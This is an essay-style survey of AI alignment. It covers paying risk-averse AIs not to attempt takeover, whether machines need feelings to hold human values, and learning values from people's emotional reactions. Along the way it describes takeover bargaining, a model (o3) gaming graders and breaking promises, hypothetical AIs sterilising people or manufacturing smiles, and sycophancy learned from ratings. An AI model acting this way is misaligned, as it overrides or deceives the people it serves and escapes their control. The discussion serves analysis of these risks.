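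### Paying an AI not to rebel

Other researchers want to change what AIs prefer, so that modest offers will satisfy them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) begins with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has an even chance of taking over the universe. This AI would accept nothing less than half the universe in place of the gamble, which is more than anyone could offer. In February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that if the world economy is worth a quadrillion dollars, the AI would want $500 trillion.

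MacAskill thinks that rebellions are rare in rich democracies largely because most people there have a lot to lose and not much to gain. He and his colleagues at Forethought would like developers to train AIs to be similarly risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Their example is an AI whose utility from $x$ dollars is

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-0.01x}$$

This can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns. Suppose a rebellion would succeed with probability $r$ and leave the AI with nothing if it failed, and suppose the AI thinks people will pay what they promised with probability $q$. It prefers the payment if $q(1 - e^{-0.01x})$ is greater than $r$, which means that

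$$x > 100\,\ln\frac{q}{q - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $q = 0.51$, an offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day. If the AI trusted people more, so that $q$ was 0.9, about $81 would be enough. But if $q$ is no greater than $r$, no offer is large enough.

The scheme depends more on trust than on money. MacAskill acknowledges that an AI can't sue over a broken promise and might suspect that the offer is a test in a simulated world. Developers do run such tests, including the one with the fictional executive and his affair, so an AI has some reason to be suspicious. Forethought proposes that people build a long public record of paying. The AI's caution also has to be balanced, since an AI that was too risk-averse would steal ten dollars whenever it was nearly certain to get away with it.

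Some critics would rather have AIs that take risks. One of them, in the online discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, suggests that a hopeless takeover attempt might help people, because it would be clearer evidence of misalignment than anything an AI revealed as part of a deal. Someone replied that payments can buy many other things that reduce the risk, without any danger that a takeover succeeds. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that deals would keep AIs quiet until one was strong enough to win, so people would get no warning. The response there is that people could pay AIs for proof of misalignment, which would provide a warning without doing damage. I find this only partly convincing, because AIs would then have a reason to fake the proof.

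Another recent proposal is to find out what an AI wants and give it that, if it is easy to provide. The best candidate is a model that wants high scores, as the late version of o3 seemed to. Developers could promise it a high score on every task unless they caught it undermining them. It would then have little to gain from cheating, and it could lose the high score. Its desire for scores would be like hunger, which isn't a noble motive but does no harm in a person who has enough to eat. The risk is that the AI also has a more ambitious goal. Satisfying its desire for scores could leave it freer to pursue that goal, just as feeding a hungry rebel gives him more time to plan the rebellion. The model might also become lazy, though developers could test for that before relying on the arrangement.

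### How large a gap in power?

These reasons to bargain don't all fail at the same point.

| Why the AI might bargain | When the reason fails |
|---|---|
| War would damage it | It can win quickly at almost no cost |
| It prefers a safe payment to a gamble | It thinks victory is at least as likely as payment |
| People's work is useful to it | People use up more of what it is short of than their work saves |
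| Courts protect its property and contracts | It can defeat whoever enforces the law, and expects more from seizure than from future trade |

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into those too weak to resist people, those strong enough to overpower them reliably, and a wide range in between where bargaining matters. People can switch off the weak ones, as they can GPT-4. Goldstein thinks the bargaining model doesn't apply to the strongest, just as it doesn't apply to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. In the formula, $p$, the AI's chance of winning, approaches 1 and its losses from war approach zero, so the smallest share it will accept approaches everything. A deal may still be possible in theory, but it would leave people with almost nothing.

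The value of people's work to an AI doesn't track how capable the AI is. A superintelligence that was short of chips might employ people for decades, while a much less capable AI with cheap robots might have no use for them. But if an AI can win with almost no losses, being useful protects only the people it wants to employ, and on whatever terms it likes. With risk-averse AIs, deals could stop working while the fear of war still deters them. An AI with a 95% chance of victory could still suffer badly in the fighting, but if it was only 90% sure that people would pay, no salary would persuade it to hold back.

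Forethought accepts that its scheme wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. It hopes people will make deals with earlier, weaker systems, including the same system earlier in its training. People would pay these systems to reveal their misalignment and help with research on aligning their successors. Such deals would be most valuable if they produced later AIs that cared about people, since those AIs would have a reason to spare humanity whatever the balance of power.

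## Does an agent need feelings to understand or adopt human values?

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a machine without feelings could care about people, or even understand what people care about. Most of their evidence comes from humans who lack some of the usual feelings, such as psychopaths and patients with certain brain injuries.

### Conveying, understanding and being moved

Suppose a girl pulls her little brother's hair and he bursts into tears. She sees from his tears that he minds, and she comes to understand that pulling hair is worse than talking in class, because it hurts someone. The next time he annoys her, she doesn't pull his hair, because she would hate to see him cry again.

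Affect (emotion, mood and bodily feeling, and their outward signs) plays a part at each step. The claim that values need affect could therefore mean that people need it to convey values, that an agent needs it to understand them, or that an agent needs it to be moved by them. Evidence for one claim may not support another. A machine that felt nothing might still learn from the boy's tears if it could recognise them. But even if it fully understood why he cried, it might still pull his hair.

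Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements rest on feeling. Its most famous defender is Hume, who also thought that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) relies on a present-day defender, the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz goes beyond Hume's point about motivation. He thinks that to judge stealing wrong is, roughly, to be disposed to feel guilty if you steal and angry if someone else does.

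Rationalists hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Immanuel Kant, the best known of them, argued that you can discover that a lying promise is wrong by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, even if you don't feel sorry for the person you would deceive.

On the rationalist view, an agent without feelings could work out what is right, and on some versions it would then be moved to do it. If Prinz is right, such an agent could know which acts people condemn but couldn't condemn anything itself, just as a colour-blind man can learn that people call ripe tomatoes red without seeing the red himself.

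Even if sentimentalism is true, an agent without feelings could still treat people well. An AI can want something, in the sense that its choices steer towards it, without feeling anything. In the formula $U = G + wH$, an agent with a large $w$ would act for people's sake whether or not helping them felt good. A sentimentalist could object that this isn't real morality, but the people it helped would be just as safe.

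### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths offer a test of whether understanding values requires feeling. They combine charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control with a lack of empathy and guilt. If moral understanding depends on feeling for others, psychopaths should have trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of other rules.

Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that the usual test began as a test for children. Children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they say that hitting or pulling hair is not fine even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional, because an authority can waive it, and the rule against hitting moral, because no authority can.

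In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave this task to a small sample of incarcerated offenders. The psychopaths among them didn't reliably draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Someone who thinks every rule is a convention should say that hitting is fine with permission, but these men tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission. Blair thought they wanted to look reformed because they hoped for early release. But the same answers could mean that they took every rule to be a moral one.

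Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a version of the test that removed the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions, told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough data to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

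Levy thinks this conclusion was premature. Once the offenders knew that half the list belonged in each group, they only had to work out how ordinary people would sort it. An anthropologist can do the same for the taboos of a culture she doesn't share. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, as you would expect if the offenders were working out other people's judgments. Those who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse.

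The objection is a good one on the question of whether psychopaths hold moral beliefs, which matters to Levy because he is asking whether to blame them. But it includes the concession that they can come to know well what other people find wrong. An AI that could learn this would know what people value, whether or not it agreed with them.

Later work on other tests suggests that the deficit is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, of how people resolve moral dilemmas and what reasons they give. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about $0.14^2$, or 2%, of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, and the lower figure could easily be chance. Even 0.14 may overstate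 moral ignorance. In one dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway train by pushing a heavy man in front of it, and a willingness to push him counts towards the deficit, although a strict utilitarian would also do it.

Abstract dilemmas may also be a poor way to detect how psychopathy affects moral judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test general principles and include little about a victim's distress. Its experiments asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, and did find that psychopathy affected judgements about frightening people. One psychopathic sex offender, asked in prison why he had felt nothing for his victims, said he didn't understand their fear. He had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. He evidently knew that his victims were afraid but didn't understand how bad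 it was for them.

The offender's remark is the best reason to think that some understanding does depend on feeling. Someone who has never minded being afraid may have to rely on what other people say about how much they mind it. But an AI would have many such accounts, because so much human writing is about fear.

A person can understand a value without being moved by it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked, for each, whether it would be acceptable to harm someone for the sake of a greater good and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it, but not more likely to call it acceptable.

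This fits an earlier conclusion by Cima and colleagues, cited by Marshall and colleagues, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have read the mixed evidence as a puzzling gap between normal moral knowledge and very immoral behaviour. But psychopaths' moral knowledge may not be entirely normal. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study that asked some American online workers what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with differences in both judgements.

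None of these studies can show what a mind with no feelings would understand. Psychopaths react normally to a picture of an attacking shark, as Gonier and colleagues point out, and abnormally to a crying baby. So they have at least some feelings to reason from, and they also grew up among other people. Language models provide more direct evidence. The ones that Cho and colleagues tested rated good and bad deeds much as people do, although none of them had a body or a childhood. Whether such models have anything like emotions is disputed, but they can clearly predict what people will condemn without having bodily reactions.

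### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence that feeling guides choice comes from a card game. The neurologist Antonio Damasio suggested that bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, help people decide by marking some options as good and others as bad. A person might notice a marker as a gut feeling, or it might influence the choice without being noticed.

In the Iowa gambling task, players turn over 100 cards from four decks. Every card wins some play money and some cards also carry a loss. Two of the decks pay \$100 a card but lose \$1,250 over every ten cards. The other two pay \$50 a card and lose \$250. So ten cards are worth

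$$10 \times 100 - 1{,}250 = -250 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10 \times 50 - 250 = +250$$

and the decks that look generous lose money in the long run.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues defend an experiment they published in 1997. They measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in the five seconds before each choice of deck. Before healthy players could explain which decks were good, they began to prefer those decks and to sweat more when about to choose a bad one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, showed no such reaction. They kept choosing the bad decks, even after several of the patients had worked out which decks were bad.

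Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland put these questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Nearly every time students in the second group chose well, they could report enough to justify the choice. They were better at naming the best decks than at choosing them consistently, perhaps because they were still trying out the others.

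Maia and McClelland (2005) reported in a later reply that at least 80% of the students knew by the 50th card that the \$50 decks were better. They added that the 1997 data showed no statistically significant increase in sweating before that point. The players may therefore have sweated because they knew a deck was risky, in which case the sweating needn't have guided their choices.

Maia and McClelland hadn't measured sweating. Fernie and Tunney (2013) did, in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, and also questioned players after every ten cards. Players did well, and most had some idea of how the decks worked by about the 20th card. But at every stage, they sweated no differently before choosing from good decks than before choosing from bad ones. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes tests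 in which payoffs changed during the game, which also failed to support Damasio's idea.

The patients' choices are harder to explain away. Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis says emotional signals help turn knowledge into action, and was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. A patient who knows that a deck is bad and picks it anyway seems to lack such a signal. Maia and McClelland think the patients have trouble giving up a habit that used to pay. One of the bad decks pays out nine times in a row before its first loss, so it looks excellent at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

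Bechara and colleagues answer that abandoning a habit also takes an emotional signal to stop. Maia and McClelland point out that the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, which helps select actions, so no signal would need to go through the body. They accept that the hypothesis could still be true.

The critics have the better evidence on sweating and gut feelings. But even on their account, some patients know which deck is bad and keep choosing it, so knowledge alone doesn't control people's behaviour. Something has to connect the two, and in people it may well be emotion, but in a machine it can be a line of code. A simple program with no body or brain could play well by trying each deck a few times, keeping a running average of the results and then mostly picking the deck with the highest average.

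The game also tests only how people pursue money for themselves. At most, it can show that feeling helps people act on what they already want, not that an agent must have feelings to want something for somebody else.

### Mammals, empathy and language

Several researchers have nonetheless drawn lessons for machines from human emotion. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. Humans share attachment, loss, anger, playfulness and anxiety with other mammals, along with much of the brain structure behind them. Sarma and Hay propose that an AI should start with these emotional systems as a rough guess at what people value, then refine the guess by watching how people behave.

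Their example of a bad start is a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. Suppose everything the robot sees of the family, such as someone stroking the cat, is twice as likely if they love the cat as if they plan to eat it. If the robot starts with odds $o$ that they love it, the number of observations it needs to be 99% sure is

$$n = \log_2\frac{99}{o}$$

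rounded up. A robot that starts out thinking the odds are a thousand to one against needs 17 observations. One that knows enough about mammals to start at even odds needs only 7, which gives it fewer chances to cook the cat in the meantime.

This is a sensible argument for giving an AI accurate beliefs about mammalian emotion, but the calculation works even if the robot feels no attachment to the cat. Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI whose own goals have a mammalian core, which seems riskier. Their list includes anger and territoriality, and a mammal that feels affection for its own young may still kill another's. They pictured this AI reading all of human literature to fill in the details. Developers have since trained models on human writing without building in a mammalian core, and the models have still learned a good deal about people's attachment to cats.

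Gonier and colleagues make the stronger claim that moral decisions require empathy. "All machines by default are psychopaths," they write. They imagine an AI that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing as it is. To slow the growth and avert extinction, the AI releases a virus that sterilises half of humanity and does no other harm. Most people would be appalled. Gonier and colleagues think this reaction comes mainly from imagining what the virus would do to oneself and one's loved ones, rather than from consulting a principle about freedom.

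That is plausible as psychology, but it isn't clear what kind of empathy the AI would need. Gonier and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from emotional empathy (feeling it too). They say at least cognitive empathy is crucial. But an AI with only cognitive empathy could foresee people's horror at its virus and still release it, like the psychopaths they compare machines to. If the AI also needs emotional empathy, Gonier and colleagues have to show that nothing else could make it care about the people it would sterilise.

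Their own survey of existing systems contains some evidence against their view. Delphi, a neural network trained on 1.7 million examples of everyday moral judgements, matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time. GPT-3, an older language model without that training, matched them about 52% of the time. No part of Delphi was built to share anybody's feelings. It made mistakes in unfamiliar cases, but its results suggest that a system doesn't need human feelings to make moral judgements like people's.

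Empathy could also be a poor guide for a powerful AI. Gonier and colleagues expect people to think about the virus in terms of themselves first, then their loved ones, then society. An AI that copied this habit might look after the few people it dealt with every day and neglect everyone else.

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues instead that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. The argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. For example, a mechanic tells a car owner that several parts need replacing. The owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may want to sell as many as possible, and only the mechanic knows which parts are worn. LaCroix holds that these problems come mainly from gaps in information, and that aligning an AI has the same structure. Closing the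 gap requires communication, which must be richer for more complicated tasks, and no other means of communication is as rich as language.

Language is rich because speakers can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of messages, and a listener can work out a new message from its parts. A car owner can groan to show a mechanic that the bill is too high, but he needs words to ask the mechanic to replace the brakes by Friday and to ring first if the parts cost more than £300. Tears, smiles and a racing pulse may be more honest signals than words, but they too fail to convey most of what a person wants.

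This is a good reason to doubt that affect alone could convey human values. But LaCroix's comparison with economics works less well for an AI that might take over. LaCroix cites the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who show that if the two sides had the same information, the owner could write a contract that controlled the mechanic perfectly, even though their interests conflict. Such a contract works because the owner can refuse to pay. People could not control an AI that had already taken over the economy by withholding payment, because it would not depend on them for money.

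Understanding what people want also doesn't guarantee that an AI will do it. The late version of o3 had learned that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, but it still usually broke its promise when it expected graders to reward breaking it. This doesn't refute LaCroix, who claims only that language is necessary, but the model in that experiment lacked motive rather than information.

### Which claim does the human evidence support?

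Feelings plausibly help children learn values. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, Blair argues that a child learns that hitting is bad by associating it with the victim's distress, which is unpleasant to see. The distress works as a punishment, so a child who doesn't mind it doesn't learn the lesson this way. Gonier and colleagues cite research that fits this account, which found that people with prefrontal damage from early in life were more aggressive and showed a strong lack of empathy.

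However, this explains how most children learn, and there may be other ways to learn. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, compared 115 young male offenders with high, medium and low psychopathy scores. Under normal rules, the three groups didn't differ in distinguishing moral wrongs from conventional ones. The highest scorers had evidently learned the distinction, perhaps from what other people said. But they tended to regard both kinds of offence as more permissible, which looks more like a difference in concern than in knowledge.

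The human evidence best supports the claim that affect is needed to be moved by values, and gives much less support to the claims about understanding and conveying them. Even the stronger support applies only to people. Evolution gave humans emotions that make other people's pain matter to them, and people who lack some of these emotions often have nothing else that makes it matter. A machine's motives come from its training, which could leave it as unmoved as a psychopath or make it care about people without feeling anything.

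## Can a machine learn what people value from their emotions?

A machine that feels nothing could still learn from the feelings people show. A cook watches diners' faces to find out whether the soup is too salty, and a camera with the right software could do the same. Since the 2000s, researchers have trained simple robots on smiles, racing pulses and brain signals. The idea that emotions could also teach a superintelligence what to value is slightly older and led to a long argument.

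### Tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to love people. He rejected fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligence might look for loopholes. He suggested that developers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He saw that a machine maximising average happiness might kill unhappy people, so he thought it should value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

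Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft of the 2008 chapter that contains his line about atoms. He asked whether the machine would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person. A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says most lay people would probably react as Hibbard did.

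Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. Any computer can tell that two photographs differ. Whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile depends on which rule the machine has learned, and the training photographs don't settle that. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures and

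$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. However many examples developers label, a vast number of these rules will fit all of them and disagree about the next one.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones it had never seen, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The network had learned to recognise clouds, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

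In an email to Yudkowsky in June 2006, Hibbard accepted that "classify" was the better word. But he pointed out that people mostly agree about how to classify things, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He had already revised his design along these lines, and had quoted the new version to Yudkowsky earlier that month. In it, one process keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it, while another learns how to act and is rewarded for people's happiness.

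Hibbard was largely right about familiar cases, since current AI models can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of one. Cases that nobody has had to classify before are harder. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. No collection of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had been in her condition.

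Yudkowsky's other objection is to the machine's goal, and it would apply even if the machine recognised smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. If it were also rewarded for people's agreement, it would manufacture that too. A commenter adds that the few smiles it earned early on would matter little to the machine compared with the number it could make later, so it would behave well mainly to win its programmers' trust.

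Someone in the 2006 discussion raised a less gruesome version, in which the machine finds the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaves them switched on. Hibbard answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy, and cited psychologists who distinguish pleasure from living well. But a machine that measured the better kind of happiness would still have reason to produce it in the easiest way.

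Hibbard eventually came to much the same view. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that his AI would have modified people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but he called it moot because of this error.

### From a smile to a reward

An affective channel works in three steps. First, a sensor picks up a sign, such as a smile. A statistical model then estimates how likely that sign is if the person approves of what the machine did, and how likely it is if they don't. Finally, the machine uses the result either directly as a reward or as evidence about what the person wants.

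Suppose a robot is learning how its owner likes the dishwasher loaded, and it starts with even odds that she approves of its method. She smiles with probability $p$ if she approves and with probability $q$ if she doesn't. After $n$ independent smiles, the odds that she approves are

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^n$$

to one. If $p$ is 0.7 and $q$ is 0.3, five smiles give odds of about 69 to one, or a probability of 98.6%. Now suppose that she is polite and often smiles at the robot even when it has stacked the bowls the wrong way up, so that $q$ is 0.6. The same five smiles give odds of about 2.2 to one, or 68%. The robot would need 28 smiles to be as sure as it was before.

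The calculation also assumes that each smile is independent evidence. If the owner smiled five times because she was in a good mood that morning, the five smiles may be no stronger evidence than one. In that case, the robot should be only 70% sure that she approves, even if she isn't especially polite.

The difference between treating a smile as a reward and treating it as evidence matters most when the robot can cause smiles itself. Suppose it discovers that it can make its owner smile by tickling her. If each smile is a reward, a smile from tickling is as good as any other, and the robot may neglect the dishes. If smiles are only evidence, the robot gains nothing by tickling her, because she would smile whether or not she liked how it had loaded the dishwasher. So $p$ equals $q$ and the odds don't change.

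This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection about the goal. A machine designed to do what people prefer, using their smiles as evidence, has no reason to manufacture smiles, but it must account for what causes them. A robot that still used the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 after tickling its owner five times would calculate a 98.6% probability that it was excellent with dishes. The machine must also aim to satisfy the preferences people have now. If it counted preferences they might later have, it could repeat the error Hibbard admitted and change people to make them easier to please.

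### Learning from faces

Early experiments used people's emotional expressions as rewards. In one (Broekens, 2007), a person watched a simulated robot learn a simple task in a grid-like world. Software converted the person's positive facial expressions into rewards and negative ones into punishments, and added these to the robot's ordinary reward for the task. The robot learned significantly faster than one that nobody was watching. Broekens (2011) describes three unsolved problems for a robot learning from such feedback: recognising that something a person does is feedback, learning from it, and doing both in real time.

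People also react to machines without meaning to teach them anything, for example when they scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to use such reactions. They showed 17 people a simulated taxi driving badly around a grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers earned more money when the taxi scored more points, so the researchers knew what the viewers wanted. They told the viewers only that a camera was recording their reactions for research.

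Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched the recordings next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, then tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Guessing would put half of the pairs of objects in the right order on average. The researchers' scores work out to about 60% on average, with the best at 78% and one worse than guessing.

Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to do the same job. Software measured how the viewers' facial muscles and heads moved, and the network learned to use these movements to predict which reward the taxi had just received. Some reactions came after the event, so the network waited briefly before each prediction. The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't trained on.

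In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that had not been told which objects were worth picking up and used their reactions as evidence. It estimated how likely each possible ranking of the objects was and acted on the most likely one. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a taxi driving at random, though that is a low standard. In seven, the ranking it rated most likely by the end led to the best behaviour.

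The researchers also tested the network on a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. They averaged its readings of different viewers' faces to rank eight of the arm's performances from best to worst. The ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, whereas guessing would average 0. So the network had learned something about faces that didn't depend on taxis, although a ranking this good required several people's reactions.

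### Learning from bodies and brains

People can partly control their expressions but mostly can't control their pulse. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, asked four experienced drivers to steer a simulated car through a maze while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. Fear diverts blood away from the fingers, which weakens the pulse there. One driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

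McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from what the driver could see. They could then estimate how calm a human driver would be in any situation without needing a human in the car. They used this estimate as part of the reward for a self-driving program:

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $\tilde r$ is the predicted calm, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the task. The tasks were to drive fast, to get far from the starting point, and to reach a goal. A crash ended the attempt and brought a large penalty.

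The program learned faster, and crashed less while learning, when its reward combined the task and calm. A $\lambda$ of about 0.25 worked well. When calm counted for too much, the car barely moved, because a stationary car rarely frightens anyone. McDuff and Kapoor also tried relying on calm at first, then gradually reducing its weight. The car quickly learned not to crash and could then learn to go faster.

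The researchers wondered whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the nearest wall, so they rewarded another version of the program for keeping away from walls, and it did worse. They believe the drivers' pulses also reflected other dangers, such as turning too fast in a narrow space. This is some of the better evidence that emotion can convey values, because the drivers' pulses supplied information that an obvious hand-written rule left out.

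More recently, in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), researchers converted people's brain responses into rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without hitting obstacles. The arm learned much better than one rewarded only occasionally for the task, and about as well as one with detailed rewards that the researchers had designed. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025) continued this line of research.

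Brain signals would be most useful where nobody can design a detailed reward, but those cases are also the hardest to test. Cui and colleagues could train their network because they had paid people to want passengers and so knew the right answers. Researchers can't pay people to want fairness and then film their faces. A system trained on people's reactions to taxi and maze tasks might transfer to larger questions, as the taxi network did to recycling, but judging whether a can is in the wrong bin is very different from judging whether a law is unjust.

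### What a face leaves out

Faces are also less informative than they seem, and context matters more than facial movements. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies that tried to link facial expressions to anger, sadness, disgust, fear, happiness and surprise. According to Krotoski's summary in *The devil's in the data when it comes to human emotions*, they concluded that expressions don't predict emotions consistently enough to justify an arrest, a hiring decision or a diagnosis.

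The taxi network avoids part of this problem because it predicts rewards without naming an emotion. Cui and colleagues knew that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. But they deliberately gave the network no information about what the taxi was doing, so that they could use it on other tasks. The network therefore lacked the context that Barrett's review found so important. Their viewers also had nothing to do except watch, whereas a person at home might be frowning at an email or smiling at a joke on the radio when the robot drops a plate.

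Even a perfect reading of someone's feelings may not reveal what they value. A patient who is terrified of injections may still want a vaccine, but a robot nurse that learned only from her pulse would withhold it. Her pulse might also race on a roller coaster she wanted to ride. McDuff and Kapoor say they used the pulse only as a sign of high arousal, which isn't the same as disapproval. Their motionless car shows what can happen when a machine treats a feeling as a complete measure of what people want.

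People who know that a machine is learning from their reactions can also change them on purpose. Cui and colleagues give the example of a robot designed to move through busy hospital corridors without disturbing anyone. Somebody who wanted it out of the way could pull faces until it learned to go elsewhere, regardless of what patients needed. The same technology could read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent and use those reactions to make the messages more persuasive.

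### Learning to flatter

A machine can learn from people's feelings without a camera. Chatbots often learn from ratings, which record how people feel about an answer just after they read it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

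Flattery makes a thumbs-up likely whether or not the answer is any good, much as politeness makes a smile likely whether or not the person is pleased. The polite owner smiled of her own accord, but a model rewarded for high ratings can learn to draw them out with flattery, just as the late version of o3 learned what graders liked. This can go wrong even when the ratings are sincere, since users may really have enjoyed the answers.

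Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, think the problem goes well beyond one update. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on what people prefer in the moment while paying too little attention to what happens to them later. They review research on how using AI affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are. The immediate benefits are often real. For example, a chatbot can comfort a lonely person, who will then rate it highly.

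The harms may appear only after months of use, when they can't be linked to any particular rating. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. Other research found that sycophantic AI can make people in a quarrel feel less responsible for it and less willing to make up. A person might rate each comforting answer highly even if the conversations as a whole left them more isolated.

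Denton and colleagues compare chatbots with the systems that recommend videos and posts. Designers once built these systems to increase clicks, views and likes. They noticed that these signals often differed from users' longer-term interests, so they tried to measure long-term value instead. But they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, which people also do when they are addicted. A chatbot company that replaced ratings with subscription renewals could make the same mistake.

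Measuring people's well-being directly would be better but much harder. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people for years are difficult to run on a large scale. Even when someone becomes lonelier, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused it, let alone which of its behaviors did. Denton and colleagues also worry about paternalism. If a company puts users' long-term good ahead of what they say they like, it has to decide what that good is, and people and cultures disagree about it.

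### Words, choices and emotions

Developers don't have to choose a single way to learn what people value. Words, choices and emotions each convey some things better than others.

| | Conveys well | Conveys badly |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasons, long-term aims and wishes about things that haven't happened | What people can't put into words or won't admit |
| Choices | What people will give up to get something | Aims they fail to live up to, and options they never had |
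| Emotions | Immediate approval or alarm | What caused the reaction, and whether the person stands by it |

Choices have an advantage over words as evidence of what people value, because choosing usually means giving something up. If a woman drives an hour to see her mother every Sunday, that is stronger evidence that she values family than her saying so. A method called inverse reinforcement learning uses such evidence to infer the rewards people seem to be pursuing. But people don't always act on their values. A machine that watched a smoker might conclude that he valued cigarettes above his health and give him more, even though he had been trying to quit for years.

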